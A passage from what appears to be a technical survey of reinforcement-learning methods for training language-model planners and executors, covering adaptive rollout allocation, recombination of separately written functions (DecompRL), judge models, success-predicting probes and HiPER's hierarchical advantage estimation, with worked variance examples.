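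The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Choi and colleagues held the baseline fixed and measured the noise of individual updates. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy after long training with GRPO, where a larger group also improves the baseline. A planner makes $MK$ attempts per problem, so the scaling results support a larger $MK$ in long runs, but they don't show how to divide it between plans and executions per plan.

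### Adaptive allocation in practice

Several methods from 2026 give more attempts to some problems than to others, usually starting from the square-root rule. Nguyen and colleagues derived the gradient variance for one problem with success rate $p$ and $n$ attempts. With rewards of ±1, it is

$$\frac{4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)}{n-1}\ \text{ for RLOO},\qquad \frac{(n-1)\,4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)}{n^2}\ \text{ for Dr. GRPO},$$

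where $\sigma_Z^2$ is the variance of the score's length. The second formula gives zero for $n=1$, because a single attempt minus its own mean is always zero. Minimizing it without restrictions would therefore reward the program for learning nothing, and Nguyen and colleagues require at least three attempts per problem. For RLOO, the best allocation is $n=1+\sqrt{a/\lambda}$, where $a=4\sigma_Z^2p(1-p)$ and $\lambda$ is set so that the total matches the budget.

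The success rates have to be predicted before any attempts are made. The VIP method does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here assumes problems with similar wording have similar success rates. It added about 1% to training time. With an average budget of eight attempts per problem, adding VIP to RLOO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 3.4% to 9.7%. Most other comparisons also favored VIP, but on AIME 2025 a 7-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts fell from 45% to 34%. Each competition has only 30 problems, so large swings are unsurprising.

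Pilot-Commit, the method in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026), measures success rates instead of predicting them. It starts with three times as many problems as it needs and makes 8 to 32 pilot attempts at each. It then keeps the problems with success rates between 12.5% and 75% and uses the remaining attempts on those. With 64 or 128 attempts per problem, it reached GRPO's best accuracy with 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer attempts. With 16, it needed at most 1.4 times fewer, and in the worst case no fewer.

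The pilot's extra attempts explain much of this difference. With 64 attempts per problem, each step generates 1.5 times as many attempts as GRPO. With 16 attempts per problem, it generates twice as many, because half of each problem's attempts are pilots and two thirds of the pilot problems are not used in that step. A pilot for choosing $K$ takes less compute because one estimate can be used for many steps.

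The other methods depart further from the square-root rule:

- Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, prove the rule for groups of problems of similar difficulty, but a learned controller makes the actual allocation. With an average of four attempts per problem, it raised the chance of at least one success in eight attempts by 5.4 to 6.0 percentage points on three model sizes.
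- Fang and colleagues derive an allocation proportional to the standard deviation but implement one proportional to the variance. A problem with a 50% success rate then gets 5.3 times as many attempts as one with 5%, instead of 2.3 times. Their average accuracy on a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 32.7%, against 29.0% for GRPO, but they also changed how the advantages are weighted.
- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, weight each problem by its estimated effect on a separate target dataset. They substitute the square of this weight for the variance, so the number of attempts grows with the weight to the power 1.5.

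These results support uneven allocation in general, but they don't show that the square-root rule is better than other sensible ways of favoring problems of medium difficulty.

Applying any of these methods to a planner requires a different measure of which problems are informative. They all treat a success rate near 50% as a sign that a problem is worth more attempts. Suppose the system solves two problems half the time, but one has plan values of 0.8 and 0.4, as in the example, while every plan for the other succeeds half the time. Both have a reward variance of 0.25, so a rule based on $p(1-p)$ treats them alike. The executor can still learn from the second problem, but its true planner gradient is zero, so attempts on it only add noise to the planner's update. Running each plan at least twice in a pilot can distinguish such problems, provided the pilot samples enough plans.

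## Estimating a plan's value with less generation

A plan's value is an average over executions, and generating them can take most of the sampling budget. If a plan divides the work into parts that the executor writes separately, the training program can test many combinations of the parts already written. It can also skip execution and score the plan with a method that takes less compute, but this usually introduces bias.

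### Recombining separately written parts

In DecompRL, the method of Decugis and colleagues, a plan is a list of functions. For each function, the planner writes a name, the types of its inputs and outputs, and a description of what it should do. The executor then writes the code for each function in a separate call. The prompt for that call contains the problem and the whole plan but none of the other functions' code, so the functions are independent given the plan:

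$$\pi(y\mid x,z)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(y_i\mid x,z).$$

Any version of one function can therefore be combined with any version of another, and the resulting program is still a fair sample from the executor. Sampling $k$ versions of each of $n$ functions takes $nk+1$ calls to the model, including one for the plan, and gives up to $k^n$ programs to test. For example, four versions of each of three functions take 13 calls and give up to 64 programs.

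Write $y_i^j$ for version $j$ of function $i$. The standard estimator puts the first versions together, then the second versions, and so on, which gives $k$ programs:

$$\hat g_{\text{standard}}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(r(y_1^{j},\dots,y_n^{j})-b\big)\Big[\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\log\pi(y_i^{j}\mid x,z)\Big].$$

The recombined estimator averages over every combination:

$$\hat g_{\text{recombined}}=\frac1{k^n}\sum_{j_1,\dots,j_n}\big(r(y_1^{j_1},\dots,y_n^{j_n})-b\big)\Big[\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\log\pi(y_i^{j_i}\mid x,z)\Big].$$

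Both estimators are unbiased, but the recombined one uses more programs to compute the credit for each function. In the standard estimator, a correct function receives no reward if the one program that contains it has a bug elsewhere. In the recombined estimator, the function's weight is the average reward of all $k^{n-1}$ programs that contain it, minus the baseline.

A baseline computed from the same batch must leave out every program that contains the version being judged, just as the planner's baseline leaves out every execution of the plan being judged. Decugis and colleagues use such a baseline, but with a soft maximum of the rewards instead of their mean. Without the baseline, rewards were much lower and stopped rising earlier.

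### Why the variance falls

The proof is short for a plan with two functions. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the code for the two functions, and let $f(X,Y)$ be the reward of the program they form, or one component of its contribution to the gradient. The Hoeffding decomposition splits $f$ into its mean $\mu$ and three deviations:

$$f_X=\mathbb{E}[f\mid X]-\mu,\qquad f_Y=\mathbb{E}[f\mid Y]-\mu,\qquad f_{XY}=f-\mu-f_X-f_Y.$$

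Here $f_X$ is the effect of the first function averaged over its possible partners, $f_Y$ is the same for the second function, and $f_{XY}$ is whatever depends on the particular pairing. The pairing term averages to zero for any given $X$ and for any given $Y$. The three deviations are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}f=V_X+V_Y+V_{XY}.$$

The $k$ matched pairs are independent of each other, so their average has variance $(V_X+V_Y+V_{XY})/k$. The average over all $k^2$ pairs is

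$$\frac1{k^2}\sum_{i,j}f(X_i,Y_j)=\mu+\frac1k\sum_i f_X(X_i)+\frac1k\sum_j f_Y(Y_j)+\frac1{k^2}\sum_{i,j}f_{XY}(X_i,Y_j).$$

Two pairing terms are uncorrelated even if they share a function. Given $X_1$, for example, the terms for $(X_1,Y_1)$ and $(X_1,Y_2)$ are independent and each averages to zero. The last sum therefore has variance $V_{XY}/k^2$, and the total is

$$\frac{V_X+V_Y}{k}+\frac{V_{XY}}{k^2}.$$

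This is smaller than the variance for matched pairs by $V_{XY}\,(1/k-1/k^2)$, which is never negative. With $n$ functions, each nonempty set $S$ of functions has one deviation, and the variance is $\sum_S V_S/k^{|S|}$.

Recombination therefore gains nothing when the reward is a sum of separate contributions from the functions, since all the pairing terms are then zero. It gains most when everything depends on the combination. If only the deviation for all $n$ functions together has any variance, the divisor is $k^n$ instead of $k$. (Decugis and colleagues put it at $k^{2n-1}$ in a closing remark, but their own formula gives $k^n$.)

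### Two functions, both needed

Suppose each of two functions independently works half the time, and the program passes only if both work. The success rate is 0.25 and a single reward has a variance of 0.1875. The chance of passing is 0.5 if the first function works and 0 if it doesn't, so $V_X=0.25^2=0.0625$. $V_Y$ is the same, which leaves 0.0625 for $V_{XY}$.

| Programs tested | Functions generated | Variance of the average reward |
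|---|---|---|
| 4 matched pairs | 8 | 0.047 |
| All 16 combinations of the same functions | 8 | 0.035 |
| 16 independently written programs | 32 | 0.012 |

Averaging over the 16 combinations gives about the same variance as averaging over 5.3 independent programs. Writing more versions of each function reduces the variance further, but the reduction relative to matched pairs can't exceed a third, the share of $V_{XY}$ in the total variance.

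Recombination reduces the variance of the gradient estimate in much the same way. Suppose each function's success rate has its own logit. A passing program always contains a working version of each function, whose score is 0.5, so without a baseline the gradient estimate for either logit is exactly half the average reward. Recombination therefore lowers its variance by 25% again. With a baseline of 0.25, the reduction is 37.5%. For the first function's logit, the baseline removes $V_X$ and leaves the other two parts unchanged, so the pairing term makes up a larger share of the remaining variance.

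The benefit grows quickly with the number of functions. The largest case in DecompRL's training has six functions with eight versions each. If we again assume that each version works half the time and all six functions are needed, one program in 64 passes. The average over eight matched programs has a variance of 0.0019, compared with 0.00025 for the average over all 262,144 combinations, almost eight times less. Testing a random 512 of the combinations gives 0.00028, so there is little reason to test them all. A group with no passing program provides no signal, and the chance of at least one pass also rises, from 12% for the eight matched programs to 98% for the full set.

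These figures depend on the assumption that each version is either right or wrong, regardless of the versions it is combined with. Decugis and colleagues checked this assumption on 20 plans that had produced at least one passing program. For 17 of them, its predictions were correct for every combination.

### What recombination does not reduce

For the same number of tests, independent programs are better, as the last row of the table shows. Recombination makes sense when a test takes much less time or money than generating another program.

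The theorem also applies to a given plan. All $k^n$ programs share that plan, so they are evidence about only one plan. Recombination reduces the execution noise in the planner's gradient but does not change $V_{\text{plan}}/M$. In the running example with plans A and B, sampling four plans leaves a variance of 0.0019 even with exact plan values.

Functions written independently can also fail together even when each is reasonable, for example if the plan doesn't specify whether positions in a list start at 0 or 1. A model that writes the whole program in one pass can follow the convention it has already used. With a budget of about 4,000 tokens, an untrained Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters solved 14% of problems by ordinary generation and 11% by decomposition. Training raised the decomposition figure to 18%. The gap was larger for Llama 3.1 8B on another benchmark, where its success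 rate with equal token budgets was 26.6% with ordinary generation and 14.5% with DecompRL.

Training the planner also leaves less to recombine. Decugis and colleagues report that plans contained fewer functions as training went on. A plan with one function has nothing to recombine, so the method becomes ordinary generation with an extra step.

### Results on programming problems

Decugis and colleagues trained the Qwen and Llama models and the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on about 15,000 competition problems. For each problem they sampled eight plans of up to six functions and eight versions of each function, then tested 512 randomly chosen combinations. The baselines, which included GRPO, generated 16 complete programs per problem. One baseline, pass@8 training, rewards the model for solving a problem at least once in eight attempts.

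These are the Qwen model's solve rates on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems:

| Tokens generated per problem | GRPO | Pass@8 training | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 500,000 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

DecompRL is clearly worse at small budgets, where a single attempt uses most of the tokens, but better from about 50,000 tokens. At 500,000 tokens, it solves about 11 more problems than GRPO and about 6 more than pass@8 training.

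The comparison accounts for tokens generated but not tests run. At 500,000 tokens, GRPO produces roughly 900 programs. DecompRL makes about 125 attempts and tests up to 4,096 combinations in each, so it may run more than 500 times as many tests. The method is meant to generate less and test more, but this means the table mostly measures search at test time. The ablations don't include a version trained without recombination, so they don't show how much the lower gradient variance contributed.

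For 512 tests, DecompRL generated about 4,000 tokens per problem, about a fiftieth of the 198,000 needed for 512 separate programs. But running the tests took 11,878 seconds of computation either way, so the total fell by only 15%, from about 14,000 seconds to 11,900. With tests running in parallel, the speedup ranged from 1.3 to 3.6 times and was largest with few GPUs and many test processes. An ordinary training step with 16 programs took 479 seconds per problem, about 4% of DecompRL's total. Decugis and colleagues recommend DecompRL for finding solutions to hard problems, and consider ordinary training more efficient when the starting model is already good.

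### Scoring plans without executing them

Many tasks have no cheap test. An agent that operates a phone has to carry out its plan on a real or simulated device, and fixing a bug in a large program can take tens of minutes. Several methods therefore replace $q(z)$ with a cheaper score $u(z)$. The planner's average gradient then has a bias of

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(u(z)-q(z))\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)\big].$$

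Errors that differ between plans can reverse the gradient's direction. If a judge scores plan A at 0.6 and plan B at 0.7 because B is better written, the gradient becomes $0.1875\times(0.6-0.7)=-0.019$ instead of 0.075. Collecting more scores from the same judge will not correct the sign.

A judge's scores can correlate strongly with real success rates and still misrank the plans for each problem. Suppose an easy problem has two plans with values of 0.9 and 0.8, and a hard problem has two plans with values of 0.2 and 0.1. If the judge scores these plans 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, its scores have a correlation of 0.96 with the true values, but they rank both pairs in the wrong order. The correlation is high because the scores separate the easy problem from the hard one, which doesn't help a planner choose between plans for the same problem.

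A better check is to execute pairs of plans for the same problem and record how much more reward the higher-scored plan in each pair earned. If the rewards are as noisy as those of A and B, 400 pairs with one execution per plan give the average difference a standard error of about 0.03. Those 800 executions are few compared with most training runs. The check needs repeating because training moves the planner toward plans that the score overrates, and those plans may have been rare at the start.

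Real executions can also correct the bias directly, in the same way that RELAX corrects a learned approximation of the reward. Score $M$ plans cheaply, execute $m$ other plans once each, and add the average error of the score:

$$\hat g=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(u(z_i)-b\big)s(z_i)+\frac1m\sum_{l=1}^{m}\big(r_l-u(z'_l)\big)s(z'_l).$$

This correction removes the bias but does little to reduce the number of executions needed. Suppose a judge rates A at 0.7 and B at 0.5, a gap half the size of the true one. With a baseline of 0.5, executing 16 plans gives a variance of 0.0026. Adding 64 judged plans lowers it only to 0.0022, because the correction reintroduces the execution noise that made up most of the variance. Cutting executions substantially therefore usually means accepting some bias.

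### Judge models

The most common substitute is a second language model that reads the plan and rates it. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Hi-Agent*, trained a phone-operating agent this way. The planner looks at the screen and writes a subgoal such as "click the Chrome icon", and the executor turns it into a tap at particular coordinates. The planner's reward has three parts:

- 0.4 if the subgoal has the right format.
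- 0.3 if the executor's action matches a stored action from a larger agent, which completed 93.2% of the tasks it was tested on.
- 0.3 if a frozen 72-billion-parameter model judges the subgoal to be valid.

Wu and colleagues describe the judge as estimating whether a subgoal will help with the task in the long run, but the criteria in its prompt are narrower. The subgoal must be a single step, follow from the current screen, refer to something visible, and involve typing only when the keyboard is open. One example in the prompt gives the full score to clicking the back button from a page of search results, with the label "Valid but unrelated to task".

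The bias is toward steps that are possible but useless, and the stored action only partly compensates for it. A useful subgoal that leads to the stored action earns 1.0, while the pointless click earns 0.7. But a useful subgoal that takes a different route also earns 0.7, so the reward doesn't favor it over the pointless click.

The trained agent completed 87.9% of 96 test tasks, compared with 60.0% for the same two-level system before training and 71.9% for the best earlier method. These results come from real runs on the device, so the reward as a whole was good enough to improve the agent. No ablation removes the judge, so its share of the gain is unknown. One could test the judge by training without it, or by replaying a task up to a given screen, letting the agent finish from each of several subgoals, and comparing the success rates with the judge's verdicts. Wu and colleagues avoided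 such replays during training because the phone emulator can't easily return to an earlier state.

*SAGE* (2026) relies on the judge more heavily. Half of the planner's reward is a critic's score for the plan and half is for format, so the reward doesn't directly include the solver's success. If a plan scores below 0.3, the solver doesn't see it and answers without a plan. The runs therefore can't show whether the critic rejected good plans, and a check of the critic would have to execute some rejected plans as well.

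A judge can also fail by giving every plan nearly the same score. Han and colleagues considered replacing their trained scorer with a prompted judge in a reward that also depends on execution. They proved that if the judge's score is constant within a group, the reward ranks plans exactly as execution alone would, so the judge does no harm but adds nothing. If the judge's score is the whole reward, a constant score provides no signal. A nearly constant score is dangerous with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so magnifies tiny differences.

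Training the judge on real outcomes helps, but the judge then inherits any flaw in those outcomes. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), a model translates a task into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a conventional solver searches for a plan. A judge learns to predict whether the solver will succeed. The solver can succeed on a faulty translation and return a plan that doesn't do what the task asked. The paper's guarantee therefore depends on how well calibrated the judge is and on how often the solver's success differs from real correctness. More training data for the judge can improve only its calibration.

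An evaluator's performance on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its performance on another. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested several types of judge and reward model on records of agents using tools, each up to 64 turns long. Performance varied a lot between tasks, and no evaluator was best in every category.

### Rollouts from a frozen policy

A less drastic saving is to do the execution once, before training, and reuse the results. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) divide successful attempts at long tasks into stretches of actions, such as going to a sink and washing an apple. To value a stretch, they run a frozen reference policy several times from the end of the stretch and average the outcomes. If two of three continuations get the clean apple into the fridge, the stretch has a value of 0.67. Their experiments used five continuations.

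Valuing whole stretches of actions instead of single actions took about 200,000 model calls on a household benchmark, compared with 750,000 for a method that starts continuations from every step. Gao and colleagues train on pairs with DPO, which makes the better item in a pair more probable relative to the worse one, rather than with a policy gradient. They use the values to filter the pairs and to present those with the largest gaps in value first. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 67.3 over three benchmarks, compared with 63.8 for the step-level method. This result supports the training method as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the value estimates.

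Such labels would have two kinds of error if used as plan values. First, they measure success under the reference policy, not the current executor. Suppose training the executor raises plan B's success rate from 0.4 to 0.9 while plan A's stays at 0.8. The stored labels still give a gradient of 0.075 toward A, although the true gradient is now −0.019.

The second is noise that never averages out. With five executions each, B would beat A 4% of the time and tie with it 10% of the time. Fresh samples correct such errors over many steps, but a stored label repeats its error whenever the program uses it. Picking the pairs with the largest estimated gaps makes this worse, since some of those gaps are large by chance.

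Both errors are easy to measure by rerunning a random sample of the labeled plans with the current executor and comparing the new gaps between plans with the stored ones. The new runs have to be separate from those used to select the pairs, or gaps that arose by chance will look real. If the order of many pairs has changed, the plans need new labels.

### Probes that predict success

The substitute that takes the least compute is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and needs only one pass of that model over the text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to predict how often a solver would succeed at a task. Its method, PROPEL, trains models to write practice tasks, not plans, but the structure is similar: one model writes a text, and its reward depends on how another model performs when given that text.

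A good practice task is one the solver manages occasionally. For mathematics and coding puzzles, Wolf and colleagues defined this as one to three successes in eight attempts. The method has four steps:

1. Generate a pool of tasks and run the solver on each one to label it.
2. Feed the tasks to a frozen copy of the generator and record its activations.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations.
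4. Train the generator with the probe's output as its reward, and a fixed penalty for invalid tasks.

Because the activations come from a frozen copy, the generator can raise its reward only by changing the text of the task, not by changing how it represents the text internally.

The probes were poor classifiers, with balanced accuracy between 59% and 66%, where guessing gives 50%. Even so, training with the probe's score as the reward raised the share of coding puzzles in the target range from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver, as measured by real solver runs. Labeling took 22,592 solver attempts, while training against the real solver took 53,664 and reached only 14.0%. One likely reason is that about nine in ten tasks initially missed the target range and received no reward, which left many groups with little or no signal, whereas the probe's score differed from task to task.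 Wolf and colleagues found that improvement correlated more closely with the spread of the probe's rewards than with its accuracy.

The bias affected what the generator learned to write. The most common topic among the coding puzzles grew from 32% to 74% of the output, nearly all of it sorting and ordering. In another experiment, the generator planted bugs in real software for the solver to fix. The share of bugs that the solver never fixed rose from 17% to 55%, while the share in the target range rose only from 22% to 27%. The probe had apparently learned to recognize bugs that were not too easy, and the generator made many that were too hard.

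Running the solver on tasks that the probe rates highly exposes such errors, and the misrated tasks can then serve as training data. Wolf and colleagues collected tasks that the probe had wrongly rated as useful, trained a second probe to reject them, and rewarded the generator with the lower of the two scores. With this reward, 15.3% of the puzzles were useful, and the share on the most common topic fell back to 32%. When they used the second probe alone, the generator switched to very easy string puzzles, and only 1.8% of its output was useful. They ran each variant only once.

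A probe for plans would take the problem and the plan as input and predict whether the executor will succeed. Its labels would hold for only one executor, so a new executor would require new labels. The prediction would also be harder than PROPEL's, because two plans for the same problem usually differ less than two unrelated tasks. Accuracy of 60% over all plans could come entirely from recognizing easy problems, so the important test is again whether the probe picks the better of two plans for the same problem.

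## Learned value functions for plans that change during a task

So far, each attempt has had a single plan. An agent working in a simulated house or on a website often replaces its subgoal several times as it learns more about the task. The training program then has to assign credit to each new subgoal and each decision to keep the old one.

Sampling could supply this credit, but it would take far more runs. ALFWorld, a common test for such agents, simulates household tasks in text, such as washing a cup and putting it in a cabinet. An attempt can last 50 turns, each made up of one action and the environment's response. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 5.6 phases per solved ALFWorld task in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*. Comparing four subgoals at each of six decision points, with four continuations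 per subgoal, would take 96 continuations, and the program would have to restore the simulated house to the right state before each one. Peng and colleagues consider this impractical. Their method, HiPER, trains a critic to predict the remaining reward instead.

### Options and semi-Markov decisions

Reinforcement learning had a formal description of such subgoals, called options, long before language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an option by three parts: the states where it can start, a policy for choosing actions while it is active, and the probability that it stops in each state. For example, "find a cup" could be an option that starts anywhere, searches the room, and stops once the agent is holding a cup. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step.

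A semi-Markov decision process extends the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, by letting a decision last any number of steps instead of one. The agent collects reward during those steps, then decides again from the state it has reached. Richard Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding a fixed set of options to a Markov decision process produces a semi-Markov one, a result that *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) restates. A planner can therefore treat a subgoal and all the actions taken under it as one long step.

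HiPER keeps this structure but replaces the fixed set of options with free-text subgoals, and the model determines when each one ends. Both levels learn from the task's reward. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes another family of methods, in which the low level receives a separate reward for progress toward its subgoal.

### Three decisions in a turn

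At every turn, HiPER's model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then a subgoal, then an action. After KEEP it copies the old subgoal, and after SWITCH it writes a new one. Let $d_t$ be 1 for a switch and 0 for a keep, and let $s_t$, $z_t$ and $a_t$ be the state, subgoal and action at turn $t$. The probability of the model's choices is

$$\pi(d_t\mid s_t,z_{t-1})\;\pi(z_t\mid s_t)^{d_t}\;\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z_t).$$

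The exponent removes the middle factor when the model keeps its subgoal, since copying involves no choice. Taking the logarithm gives three scores, and each gets its own advantage:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\Big[A_t^{\text{switch}}\nabla\log\pi(d_t\mid s_t,z_{t-1})+d_t\,A_t^{\text{subgoal}}\nabla\log\pi(z_t\mid s_t)+A_t^{\text{action}}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z_t)\Big].$$

Two value functions define the advantages. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ is the expected remaining reward when the agent is about to write a new subgoal, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,z)$ is the expected remaining reward when it is about to act under subgoal $z$. If the agent chose only one plan per task, these would be $J$ and the plan value $q(z)$. The probability of switching is $\beta_t$, and $Q(s,z,a)$ is the expected remaining reward after the agent chooses action $a$.

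| Decision | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Keep or switch | $(d_t-\beta_t)\,\big(V^{\text{high}}(s_t)-V^{\text{low}}(s_t,z_{t-1})\big)$ |
| New subgoal | $V^{\text{low}}(s_t,z_t)-V^{\text{high}}(s_t)$ |
| Action | $Q(s_t,z_t,a_t)-V^{\text{low}}(s_t,z_t)$ |

Switching has value $V^{\text{high}}$ and keeping has value $V^{\text{low}}$, so the expected value before the decision is $\beta_tV^{\text{high}}+(1-\beta_t)V^{\text{low}}$. Subtracting this average gives the first row.

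Peng and colleagues state the theorem for discounted rewards, where each turn of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma\le1$. Their formula, like most policy gradient code, leaves out a factor of $\gamma^t$ on the terms for turn $t$, so it is exact only for $\gamma=1$.

### Generalized advantage estimation

The program doesn't know the true values, so it has to combine the critic's predictions with the rewards it observes. The standard way to do this comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the temporal-difference residual, which measures how much the outlook changed over one turn:

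$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Using $V(s_{t+1})$ in place of the rewards still to come is known as bootstrapping. In a sum of consecutive residuals, the intermediate predictions cancel. This leaves the observed rewards, one prediction at the end and $-V(s_t)$ at the start. The generalized advantage estimator weights later residuals less:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

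With $\lambda=0$ the estimate is a single residual, which has little variance but is biased unless the critic is exact. With $\lambda=1$ it is the observed return minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline and its errors don't bias the gradient. If the goal is to maximize undiscounted reward, $\gamma<1$ also biases the gradient, even with a perfect critic. Schulman and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$.

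### Hierarchical advantage estimation, step by step

HiPER applies this estimator twice, once to the turns within a subgoal and once to whole subgoals. Suppose the agent has to wash a cup and put it in a cabinet, with a reward of 1 for success and $\gamma=1$, but it puts the clean cup in a drawer and fails.

| Turn | Decision | Subgoal | Action | $V^{\text{high}}(s_t)$ | $V^{\text{low}}$, old subgoal | $V^{\text{low}}$, current subgoal |
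|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switch | Find a cup | Go to the counter | 0.50 | none | 0.60 |
| 2 | Keep | Find a cup | Take the cup | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | Switch | Wash it and put it away | Wash the cup | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Keep | Wash it and put it away | Put it in a drawer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

**Actions.** A segment is the run of turns under one subgoal. If the next segment starts at turn $n$, the residuals are

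$$\delta_t=\begin{cases}r_t+\gamma V^{\text{low}}(s_{t+1},z)-V^{\text{low}}(s_t,z) & t<n-1,\\[2pt] r_t+\gamma V^{\text{high}}(s_n)-V^{\text{low}}(s_t,z) & t=n-1.\end{cases}$$

Turn 1 has a residual of $0.65-0.60=+0.05$. Turn 2 is the last of its segment, so its residual uses the high-level value and is $0.80-0.65=+0.15$. With the old subgoal's value it would be $0.50-0.65=-0.15$, and taking the cup would look like a mistake, because continuing to search for a cup is useless once the agent holds one. The residuals for turns 3 and 4 are $+0.05$ and $0-0.90=-0.90$.

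An action's advantage is the sum of the residuals from its turn to the end of its segment, with weights $(\gamma\lambda)^l$ as before. For $\lambda=1$ this gives +0.20, +0.15, −0.85 and −0.90. What happens at the drawer doesn't lower the advantages of the actions that find the cup. A flat estimator with $\lambda=1$ would subtract each state's value from a return of 0, so every turn would get a negative advantage.

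The residual for taking the cup still depends on a random choice the agent makes afterwards. It is +0.15 because the agent then switched subgoals, and would have been −0.15 if the agent had kept the old one. If the agent switches 80% of the time, the average value at that point is 0.74. Option-critic uses this average to compute the residual, which removes the noise from that choice.

**Subgoals.** For a segment from turn $m$ to turn $n-1$, the residual treats the whole segment as one step:

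$$\Delta_m=\sum_{t=m}^{n-1}\gamma^{t-m}r_t+\gamma^{n-m}V^{\text{high}}(s_n)-V^{\text{high}}(s_m),\qquad \hat A_m=\Delta_m+\gamma^{n-m}\lambda\hat A_n.$$

The residuals are $0.80-0.50=+0.30$ and $0-0.80=-0.80$. With $\lambda=1$, the advantages are $-0.50$ and $-0.80$. With $\lambda=0.95$, which HiPER used at both levels, the first subgoal's advantage is $-0.46$, although both of its actions received positive credit and its true advantage is $0.60-0.50=+0.10$. These errors cancel over many attempts, but with such a high $\lambda$ the subgoals' advantages include most of the noise from later events.

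**Switching.** The program puts the critic's predictions into the formula from the table of advantages. The agent switched at turn 3, where its switching probability was 0.8, so the advantage of switching is $(1-0.8)(0.80-0.50)=+0.06$. If the switching probabilities at turns 2 and 4 were 0.2 and 0.1, the advantages of keeping the subgoal would be +0.02 and +0.01. The observed reward isn't in this formula, so it can influence the switching decision only through the critic's training.

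The critic learns from one-step targets of the same form. This failure sets the target for $V^{\text{high}}(s_3)$ to 0, while the target for $V^{\text{high}}(s_1)$ is still 0.80. Each high-level update therefore carries the effect of an outcome back by one segment, so the effect takes about six updates to reach the start of a task with six subgoals, however many turns each subgoal lasts.

According to Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, HiPER then standardizes the three kinds of advantage separately over each batch. The gradient theorem doesn't cover this step. In the example, the switching advantages are at most 0.06 and the action advantages reach 0.90, but after standardization both have a standard deviation of 1. Since one model makes all three decisions, this changes how much each kind of decision influences the model's updates. It also magnifies small errors in the critic's comparison of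 keeping and switching.

### What the theorems guarantee

Peng and colleagues prove that their gradient estimate is unbiased if both value functions are exact and $\lambda=1$ at both levels. The flat estimator has a stronger guarantee, since it is unbiased at $\lambda=1$ with any critic. In HiPER, only the subgoal advantage has this stronger guarantee. The action advantage always contains $V^{\text{high}}(s_n)$ from the hand-over, and the switching advantage consists entirely of predictions. If the critic's value for $s_3$ were 0.60 instead of 0.80, the residual for taking the cup would be −0.05 instead of +0.15, and further samples would not correct this error.

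The other theorem is that, under the same conditions, the action advantage has no more variance than the flat one, because the baseline accounts for the current subgoal and the hand-over replaces the random outcomes of later segments with their average. The theorem doesn't cover the subgoal advantage, the switching advantage or the gradient.

A less noisy advantage can still produce a noisier gradient. In the two-plan example, subtracting the exact plan value instead of the mean reward of 0.5 lowers the variance of the advantage from 0.25 to 0.22 over both plans, as the theorem predicts. But it raises the variance of the gradient for plan A's one-logit executor, whose scores are 0.2 and −0.8:

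| Baseline | Gradient after a success | Gradient after a failure | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.5\times0.2=0.10$ | $-0.5\times-0.8=0.40$ | 0.0144 |
| 0.8 | $0.2\times0.2=0.04$ | $-0.8\times-0.8=0.64$ | 0.0576 |

The average gradient is 0.16 in both rows, but the variance is four times as high with the plan's own value. The same happens under plan B, where the variance rises from 0.0024 to 0.0096. For a success rate $p$ and a baseline $b$, the variance is $p(1-p)(1-p-b)^2$, so the best baseline is $1-p$, which equals the plan's value $p$ only when $p=0.5$.

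This executor is an extreme case, and value baselines usually come close to the optimal ones. Keane and Gao trained PPO 50 times with a learned optimal baseline and 50 times without one on each of two simulated control tasks. The optimal baseline made no meaningful difference to a walking robot, and a lunar lander learned slightly faster without it. It was also harder to learn, and when used alone it reduced the variance less than a learned value function did.

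In the same experiments, bootstrapping reduced the variance far more than any baseline. This result supports HiPER's hand-over, which the counterexample doesn't affect. By the Rao-Blackwell argument, replacing the later rewards with their exact average can't raise the variance of that turn's gradient term. In practice a critic estimates that average, and its errors can bias the gradient.

### How good the critics are

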